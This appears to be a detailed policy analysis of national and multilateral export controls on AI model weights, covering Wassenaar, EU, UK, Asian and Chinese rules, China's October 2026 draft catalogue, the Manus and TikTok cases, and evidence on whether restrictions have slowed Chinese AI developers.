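The 2022 list also rates computers' performance only on calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more, whereas developers mostly train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A chip that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is. Governments that wanted to control AI chips therefore needed a new entry, which Russia could block.

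The closest match for some models is the entry on hacking tools, which covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. Some general-purpose models can write working attacks, but their developers did not specially design them to do so. If a company fine-tuned a model only to write attacks, an export authority could reasonably treat its weights as controlled, provided it accepted that weights are software. The list exempts vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents only from the controls on technology, so a security company might not be able to use that exemption for weights classed as software.

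The cryptography entries are less relevant because they control products that encrypt data, which a language model's weights do not do. Encrypting a weights file for storage does not turn the weights into an encryption product, although the software that encrypts them may need its own classification.

Even if members added an entry for weights, the list's general notes would exclude software or technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on its further distribution. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share would therefore be exempt, much as under the EAR. The notes also exclude software sold at retail without restriction, if customers can install it without much help.

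### Matching controls outside the consensus

Western governments responded to the deadlock by writing similar entries into their own laws. Spain began in 2023, and the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan and the United States followed in 2024 with controls on quantum computers and some chip technology. The United States encouraged this by waiving many of its new licence requirements for countries with matching controls. Hogan Lovells also names the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that the national lists may differ in wording and coverage.

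The European Union brought these controls together in its common list in November 2025. EU law lets the European Commission update the list to reflect international commitments that member states have accepted, but Wassenaar had not agreed on these items. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission could then add the items without Russia's agreement.

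The new entries are called the 500 series. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the 5 in a code such as 4A506, which covers quantum computers, marks an autonomous EU control. The letter D marks software and E marks technology, so governments could list model weights under an existing category.

They have not done so. The tables in the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), which explains the UK version of the series, list advanced chips, computers that contain them and quantum computers, but no AI models. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes a further EU update in September 2026 that adds more computing chips and chipmaking equipment. The article does not mention models either. The UK planned to introduce its own changes on advanced computing on 1 December, according to a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions'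 *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The EU considers AI a critical technology alongside semiconductors (CMS, *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update*). So far, it has controlled the hardware that runs AI but not the models.

### The European Union and the Netherlands

European exporters must also check the end-use clauses (catch-alls) in the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its national authority says the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority.

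Article 4 also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, but it is doubtful whether this includes China. The regulation counts only embargoes adopted by formal decision of the Council of the EU, the UN Security Council or the OSCE, a European security organisation. The EU's embargo on China comes from a political declaration by European leaders in 1989.

Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Cyber-surveillance items are those specially designed for covert surveillance, for example by extracting or analysing data from telecoms systems. A general-purpose model does not meet that description, but a version fine-tuned to find dissidents in intercepted messages might.

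Member states can also require licences for other unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power to control advanced chipmaking machines. It could do the same for model weights, but does not appear to have done so. The Dutch government revised its national measures in November 2025 because the EU list had changed, but Dutch developers still have to check both the EU and national rules.

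The EU may eventually change these clauses. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* invited comments on the whole regulation, including Article 5, between July and October 2026. The consultation is part of a routine evaluation and does not propose a control on AI models.

### The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada

The British military end-use clause is easier to apply to China because ministers added China to the clause's list of destinations in 2022. The government can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for the Chinese military, police or security forces.

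Since 13 May 2026 the government has also been able to require a licence when goods or technology might be diverted to a sanctioned destination or user, according to Brohi's *Goods exporters face stringent requirements under new compliance measures*. Akin's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* lists the sanctions regimes covered, which include those on Russia, Iran and North Korea but none on China. The power could still affect a sale of model weights to a Chinese company if officials feared that the company would pass them to Russia.

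Japan also combines a list of controlled items with a catch-all for weapons. The catch-all treats computer programs as a kind of technology, but the technology must relate to the design, production or use of goods. It is unclear whether general-purpose weights would meet that test. South Korea requires a "situational licence" for unlisted items that are likely to end up in weapons programmes, which can include items in electronic form. Neither country appears to list general-purpose weights.

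Global Affairs Canada applies most of its dual-use controls to every destination except the United States. Canada's catch-all is narrower than Britain's because it covers weapons of mass destruction and missiles but not ordinary military use.

| Jurisdiction | Entry for general-purpose weights | What could still require a licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including France and the Netherlands | None | Weapons of mass destruction; surveillance tools; national security measures; possibly military use |
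| United Kingdom | None | Weapons of mass destruction; use by military, police or security forces; diversion to a sanctioned country |
| Japan | None apparent | Weapons use, if the weights count as related technology |
| South Korea | None apparent | Likely diversion to weapons |
| Canada | None apparent | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles |

### Sending closed weights to China in December 2026

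A French developer wants to give a partner in Shanghai a copy of its best closed model to answer customers' questions for online shops. Under EU law, sending the file electronically or making it available for download in China is an export. But the developer doesn't need a licence, because the model's weights are not on the EU's control list and the developer knows of no link to weapons or repression.

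The developer would, however, need a licence if French officials learned that the partner also worked on missiles and told the developer. It would probably also need one if it had fine-tuned the model specifically to write cyberattacks. The case would be harder if the partner supplied ordinary software to the Chinese army, because of the doubt over the 1989 embargo. France might then have to use its national power to control unlisted items.

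A British developer could also send its weights to the online shopping company without an export licence. If the partner supplied the Chinese army, the British government could use its military end-use clause without having to settle any question about the embargo.

UK ministers can also act outside export law. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block deals over companies and sensitive assets, including software and designs. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. They could probably block a licence for closed weights in the same way, after reviewing the deal, without adding AI models to any control list.

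American law would seldom change the result. Even if the French developer had built its model on closed American weights, it would not usually need an American licence to send the file to an ordinary company in Shanghai.

### Why an American control depends on allies

If only American law controlled the export of weights, the Shanghai company could still approach developers in other countries. American companies also store weights in foreign data centres, where they rely on local police and courts to deal with a theft. BIS's diffusion rule covered foreign models trained on American-designed chips, but BIS would still have needed French cooperation to search a laboratory in Paris or question its staff.

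Canada already gives the United States some help by requiring a permit to re-export many American goods and technologies, so that foreign buyers cannot use Canada to avoid American controls. However, a general permit covers most destinations, so this requirement would do little to keep weights out of China unless Canada narrowed the general permit.

The diffusion rule offered easier terms to 18 places, partly because BIS trusted their measures against diversion, as Morrison Foerster explains. The list included ten of the EU's 27 members. On the day BIS published the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the restrictions on some member states and said it was in America's interest to sell the EU advanced chips without limits.

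Their complaint was about chips, but the division would also have complicated sharing weights within the EU. Companies can send most dual-use items between EU countries without a licence. EU law would therefore have let a Paris company share its closed weights with a Warsaw company, while American law could have required a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

Governments also disagree about which countries to trust. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated dual-use open general export licence* lists the destinations covered by the EU's general authorisation for exports of many listed items to close partners. They include Switzerland and Iceland, which the American list left out, but not South Korea or Taiwan, which were on the American list.

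By summer 2026 European governments were more worried about losing access to American models than about China obtaining them. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), they wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate it. The June order had just shown that Washington could cut off allies along with everyone else.

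The State Department's April warnings about distillation do not appear to have led any allied government to adopt export controls or sanctions against the practice. Allied export lists would do little to stop distillation, because a distiller never receives the weights.

### What a joint control would need

No government appears to have published a draft of a joint control on weights, but there are broader proposals for how allies could agree on one. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein suggested a new regime of like-minded countries for technologies that the existing regimes handle badly. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission favoured common EU controls on items whose control some Wassenaar members had blocked, and the 500 series put that idea into practice.

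The 500 series would be the quickest way to add weights, because allied governments already use it and Russia has no veto. All the EU's member states would still have to accept the commitment. The process is also slow for a technology that changes every few months. The EU's September 2026 update reflects decisions the regimes made in 2025, and the Council and European Parliament then had two months to examine it.

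Governments could avoid arguing over whether model weights are software or technology by naming a model's parameters directly, as BIS did in ECCN 4E091. They would still have to decide how to treat partial copies. A developer can fine-tune an open-weight model by training an adapter, a small file of adjustments that leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter is useless alone, but a recipient in Shanghai can download the rest of the model. A control on complete models alone would not cover the adapter, but controlling every adapter would burden thousands of small companies.

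The American rule set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. The EU's AI Act, which regulates the safety of AI systems, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. The 405-billion-parameter example used earlier, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, falls between the two. European governments might prefer the number already in their law, but an export control at that level would cover many models no better than those Chinese developers already have. The higher number would cover fewer such models, but governments would still have to revise it as training methods improved.

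Customs officers can count chips in a crate, but they cannot tell from an encrypted model file how much computation was used to train it, so export authorities would have to rely on developers' records. The AI Act would help within the EU because it requires developers to document the computation they use and notify the Commission about the largest models. The UK has no comparable law. Even good records would not show that an employee had secretly copied the file.

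A developer could avoid a joint control by publishing its weights, as with the American rule. If governments removed the exemption for published material, they would restrict researchers and small companies at home while Chinese developers continued to publish their weights.

Allied controls are most effective when a few companies make something that China cannot. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China by refusing export licences. No ally has comparable control over the supply of AI models.

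The United States is also in a weak position to propose a multilateral control on model weights because it deleted its own in November 2026. American diplomats would be asking France and Japan to require a license for exports that a California developer can usually make without one.

Allies could more easily coordinate the end-use powers they already have. If British intelligence found that a Shanghai company was working on missiles, Britain could warn France, Japan and Canada, and each government could tell its developers that they needed a licence to supply the company. This would require no new definition of weights and no computation threshold. It would work only if the governments were willing to share intelligence, and only against buyers they had identified.

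## China's own export controls and its response

China proposed an export control on large AI models on 16 October 2026, five weeks before the United States deleted its own entry for model weights. China already had a suitable legal tool in the catalogue that its commerce and science ministries have maintained since 2001, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

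### The catalogue and the TikTok sale

Chinese law treats many kinds of deals as technology exports, including assigning a patent to a foreigner, licensing know-how and providing technical services across the border. Selling a company can therefore amount to exporting its technology.

An exporter of restricted technology first applies to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to review the application. If they approve it, they issue a letter of intent, which the exporter needs before starting substantive negotiations or signing a contract. The exporter then submits the signed contract and waits up to 15 working days for the licence. Officials can therefore stop a sale before the two sides agree on terms.

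The ministries added several AI techniques to the restricted list on 28 August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating to sell TikTok's American business under pressure from President Trump. The new entries included speech synthesis, voice interfaces, automated exam marking and "personalised information push" based on data analysis. The last entry describes the algorithm that chooses each TikTok user's videos. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules. It would have kept the algorithm under a proposed deal with Oracle and Walmart, which the companies never completed.

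In March 2023 China's commerce ministry said that a forced sale of TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need Chinese approval. The following year Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. When the two governments reached an outline agreement in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business and committed to retraining the algorithm on American users' data.

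The catalogue gave Beijing a say in a sale that American law required, and ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it. The catalogue's influence on that decision is hard to judge, because ByteDance also had a commercial reason to keep technology it uses in its other apps.

Later revisions kept the recommendation entry. One in December 2023 shortened the catalogue from 164 items to 134, and another in July 2025 added battery technology, but neither added general-purpose language models.

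### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Manus case involved a company that had already moved out of China. In March 2025 Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports without step-by-step instructions. That summer it became a Singaporean company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) adds that the move followed a $75 million funding round led by the American firm Benchmark, and let the company avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

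Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Within days, the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In spring 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to reverse the purchase.

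News reports give national security as the reason but do not name the law behind the order. The most likely basis is a set of 2021 measures on the security review of foreign investment, because an office at the NDRC runs those reviews. The measures let officials order the investor in a completed deal to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. Chinese law makes such decisions final. If the NDRC did rely on these measures, it treated the purchase of a Singaporean company as a foreign investment in China.

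Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order*. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had generated since the purchase. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the outcome "a rare unwinding".

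Founders can no longer assume that moving their headquarters and cutting their Chinese workforce will put technology they developed in China beyond Beijing's reach. Moving to Singapore helped Manus with American investment rules but did not protect its sale from Beijing's order. The order may have worked partly because advertisers based in China provided about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024. A buyer with no Chinese business would have had less to lose by resisting. The order also came months after the purchase and could not remove any knowledge Meta's engineers had gained by then.

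There is less evidence about restrictions on researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might disclose secrets or be detained. China does not appear to have published any general rule that bars AI researchers from traveling or foreigners from investing in AI laboratories. The Manus order suggests that officials can intervene in individual deals without such a rule.

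### The October 2026 draft

China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

Across the draft's three fields (AI, biomedicine and solar power), the ministries would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. One ban would cover AI techniques for generating and altering malicious code. Exporting AI techniques for finding software flaws would require a licence.

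Some of the controls depend on a model's training data. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains in *谭谈* that the draft would prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data", whatever their size. Chinese law uses that term for data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. The draft would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. It would also restrict exports of high-performing agents, and prohibit exporting those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

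Other criteria that Yuyuan Tantian mentions are training with more than 10^26 operations, having more than two trillion parameters, and performing among the world's top ten. BIS chose the same computation figure for ECCN 4E091. The parameter figure could matter more in practice, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For example, training a model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25, operations on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a fifth of the computation figure, although the model is well over the parameter figure.

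The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the rules would apply to any way of doing business abroad that moves restricted technology out of China. The explanation appears in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Chinese question-and-answer statement carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not covered |
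| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' devices | Not covered |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, licence needed |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the draft exempts APIs. The draft therefore has the same gap as the American diffusion rule and would do little to prevent distillation.

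One part of the policy, already in force since 16 October, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, even if they had begun the export earlier. They must state the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and their expected earnings. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Registration is also compulsory when ownership or control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign party. A start-up planning to move to Singapore, as Manus did, would therefore have to notify the ministry before transferring a listed technology to a Singaporean parent. Officials could then examine the move before a foreign buyer appeared, instead of trying to undo a completed sale.

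DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not give the company its first access to foreign markets. Two registrations within a week suggest that the process can be quick for companies Beijing wants to support, but they are little evidence of what happens when officials object. Lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now want clearer practical guidance.

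### Publishing open weights under the two systems

Before October, observers disagreed about whether Beijing would let Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in the rules might be near, as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 caught up with the leading models. That month, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. Some people took the remark as settled policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

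The October draft favours publication but gives officials advance notice of it. If a model meets the draft's criteria for restriction, a developer in California can post its weights without telling BIS, and the published weights then fall outside the EAR. A developer in Shanghai must register now, and would need a licence once the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry says that these licences would be automatic and that companies could export almost as soon as they filed. The Chinese controls would also stop applying after publication, because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

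For an ordinary release, the difference in practice might be a form and a short wait. But the Chinese system requires a company to contact the government before it publishes a model, which gives officials a chance to ask questions or press the company to hold the model back. Officials could also change the catalogue, which the ministry says it will adjust as technology develops. The automatic licence would presumably not help a developer whose model was on the prohibited list, for instance because it was trained on core data. A Chinese company also has no protection in court comparable to the First Amendment.

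Yuyuan Tantian argues that the United States, through the diffusion rule, sorts countries into groups, while China regulates particular acts of export. This is partly true, because the draft's technical criteria apply to every destination. But China also favours a group, since the commerce ministry promises easier terms for some exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

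### Beijing's replies to Washington

Chinese officials have called the American accusations of distillation groundless and said that distillation is a standard technique. The commerce ministry gave a fuller defence on 20 October, after the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over Google's trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed Chinese AI companies' rapid progress to "long-term commitment to basic research" and sustained investment.

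That addresses the claim that copying explains China's progress, but not the claim that companies used false accounts. The ministry did not offer an investigation or any records from the accused companies.

In the same statement, the ministry condemned an American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services. It called the order an overextension of national security and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead.

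Beijing has responded similarly to chip controls. In June, after BIS confirmed its licence requirement for chips sent to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports. The ministry was more forceful on 17 November, the day after BIS released the remote access rule. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and who said "China will take countermeasures" if the United States persisted.

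The ministry did not name any countermeasures. Its warning came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so it may have been partly a bargaining position.

### What China could do in return

China has used several trade measures against American companies in other disputes, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have used any of them over AI models.

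The commerce ministry can put a foreign company on its **unreliable entity list**, created in 2020, and forbid it to trade with or invest in China. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, a Canadian research firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips, and barred Chinese organisations from sharing information with it. A listing would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI less, because they already refuse to sell their models in China.

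The **Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law** of 2021 lets the government freeze foreigners' property in China, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to do business with them. In October 2024 China imposed such sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries because it depended on a Chinese supplier. The law also forbids anyone to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue for damages. A Malaysian data centre that evicted a Chinese tenant because of the remote access rule could therefore face a lawsuit in China. An operator with Chinese assets or suppliers would have to weigh that risk against losing access to American chips.

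**Mineral export licences** put much more pressure on the United States because factories there and in allied countries need Chinese materials. In 2023 China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in April 2025 it added seven rare earths. Broader rules announced that October dealt most directly with AI, as they would have required case-by-case review of rare earth exports for making the most advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. They also covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology. China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of the trade truce in which BIS suspended its 50% ownership rule.

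Refusing mineral licences would also cost China sales and encourage other countries to open their own mines and refineries. It could push the United States to restrict more of the chips that Chinese AI developers still rely on. These risks give China a reason to threaten refusals more often than it carries them out, particularly while the two governments keep extending parts of the truce.

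## What the restrictions have changed so far

The most direct evidence that American measures have slowed Chinese AI developers comes from anonymous sources. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026, in a story carried by The Business Times, that Z.AI had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source thought the new American limits on rented chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

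If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects major releases to come 12 months or more apart instead of six, according to sources cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). That would delay its next model, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. A person familiar with the company also said that safeguards had already slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

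The only observed effect here is that GLM-5.5 is late. The explanation for the delay comes from one person, and the rest is forecast. The remote access rule can hardly explain a missed November target, because it took effect on 19 November and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule does not cover smaller rentals and allows licences for larger ones. People close to a laboratory may also prefer to blame Washington for a delay that had other causes.

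Still, the forecast is plausible. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

### What Chinese developers released in the autumn

After K3 appeared in July, Chinese developers released fast, cheap models but no flagships for about three months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. The commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many people took the lull as proof that Chinese models depended on distillation, because it followed the tightening of American defences.

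Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. 佘 calls it the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, not a new base model (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Distilled answers are especially useful in this later stage of training, and Moonshot may have had plenty of them. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to the company, up from the 3.4 million it reported in February. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it collected before the defences improved, or on answers from other companies' models.

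Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, also builds on an existing model, with 750 billion parameters, although Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Reusing a base model saves a lot of computing power, so both releases fit the theory that Chinese laboratories are short of chips. They are weak evidence for it, because developers with plenty of chips also reuse base models.

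The companies' release dates give mixed evidence of the restrictions' effect. Moonshot has kept releasing a new version roughly every three months. Data from the research group Epoch AI show K2 Thinking released in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October.

Z.AI seems to have slowed down. From GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it released each new version 51 to 83 days after the last. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) praised its coding, and GLM-5.4 came at least 94 days after GLM-5.3. This longer gap agrees with the Reuters report, but it is a single interval, and Z.AI was working on the much larger GLM-5.5 at the same time.

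### How far behind the best open-weight models are

If the restrictions were working, the best Chinese models should be falling further behind the best American ones. Most published measurements of this gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1. By this measure, Moonshot was closer to the leaders after the defences tightened than before. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. Raschka also warns that American laboratories may have reached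 the same scores earlier with private models.

A gap measured in points changes even faster. When K3.1 Pro appeared, the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the open-weight models' deficit on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle".

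Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap had grown slightly before either the autumn defences or the remote access rule. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an OpenAI model released six months before it.

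The choice of test explains some of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and an old test shows little difference between good models once they all do well on it.

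Results also vary by skill. In October, Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that this gap has "broadly held". Other figures suggest China is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3%.

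None of these measurements shows a clear break in autumn 2026. Even a clear break would not be enough to establish the cause, because the gap also widens when American companies speed up. Amazon faces none of the restrictions on Chinese companies, yet the open-weight model it released on 1 December was 175 days behind by Raschka's count, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

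At least four things could have slowed Chinese developers this autumn: American law, the American companies' own defences, a shortage of chips, and the ordinary problems of training a large model.

The companies' defences and the law came within three months of each other. Anthropic began restricting access to its models' reasoning at the end of August, though no law required it to, and estimates that this cut what distillers collected by 90% or more. If safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, as Reuters's source believes, the companies were mainly responsible for the delay, although government pressure may have encouraged them.

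A rule can also affect behaviour before it takes effect. On 31 August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) described the restrictions that Washington was considering. This gave data centres almost three months to turn away Chinese customers, and Chinese developers the same time to finish training on rented chips. Turning customers away would make the rule's effect appear early, while finishing training beforehand would hide it for a while.

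Chip supply is hard to measure from outside. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A laboratory that loses a rental may stay on schedule by using smuggled chips, which would make the rule look less effective at ending rentals than it was.

Delays are also normal. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a first attempt at that size could run late without any interference.

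### Costs and side effects

The clearest early effects of the remote access rule are on the companies that rent out chips. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York exchange for computing capacity, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Jain did not name the data centres, and his exchange benefits when sellers need buyers. On Liquid Compute's price index, renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

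That is a fall of 7%, but the price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. A data centre that lost the tenant of 1,000 B300s would forgo about $63 million a year at the November price, so it would want to find another customer quickly, and with demand this strong it probably could. Buyers of new B300s wait 26 to 40 weeks, which also suggests that Nvidia can find other buyers for many of the chips that these data centres no longer order.

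Malaysia has chosen to cooperate. Its government told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the American rule, Stan reports. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry also had operators told not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, likewise expects financiers to be among the main losers. Wen (2026) notes in *US chip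 curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that American lawmakers want to add more export controls to the annual defence bill, so investors must also allow for further changes.

A former project manager in Shanghai predicted that up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators often reserve far more electricity than they need, to lock in the price. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built, even without the rule.

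The costs to American companies are less clear. SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business includes deals that may still go ahead. Wang expected cloud providers and data centres to face more compliance work, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost.

Some Chinese AI companies seem to be moving to Chinese chips. Z.AI has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on them, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. The rule cannot have prompted Z.AI's data centre, which must have taken far longer than a few weeks to plan and build. The older chip controls and Z.AI's place on the Entity List are likelier reasons. The rule is a more plausible reason for Moonshot's plans, but the company is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe, where the same licence threshold applies. Some Chinese buyers still pay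 up to $3.4 million for an Nvidia B300 server on Shenzhen's grey market.

### What each measure has done

| Measure | Since | Whom it binds | Intended change | Observed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips | October 2022 | Exporters of American chips | Less computing power for Chinese developers | Developers rented chips abroad; smugglers brought others in |
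| Z.AI's Entity List entry | January 2025 | Anyone sending Z.AI American items | Slower progress at Z.AI | Rapid growth and leading open-weight models |
| Bans on Chinese models in government | January 2025 onwards | Agencies, their staff and some contractors | Less official use | No published figures on use |
| China's registration rule | 16 October 2026 | Chinese exporters of listed technology | Earlier notice to officials | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered; open releases continued |
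| Sanctions over Google's secrets | 19 October 2026 | Americans and others dealing with five Chinese entities | Less theft, and less money for it | No known change |
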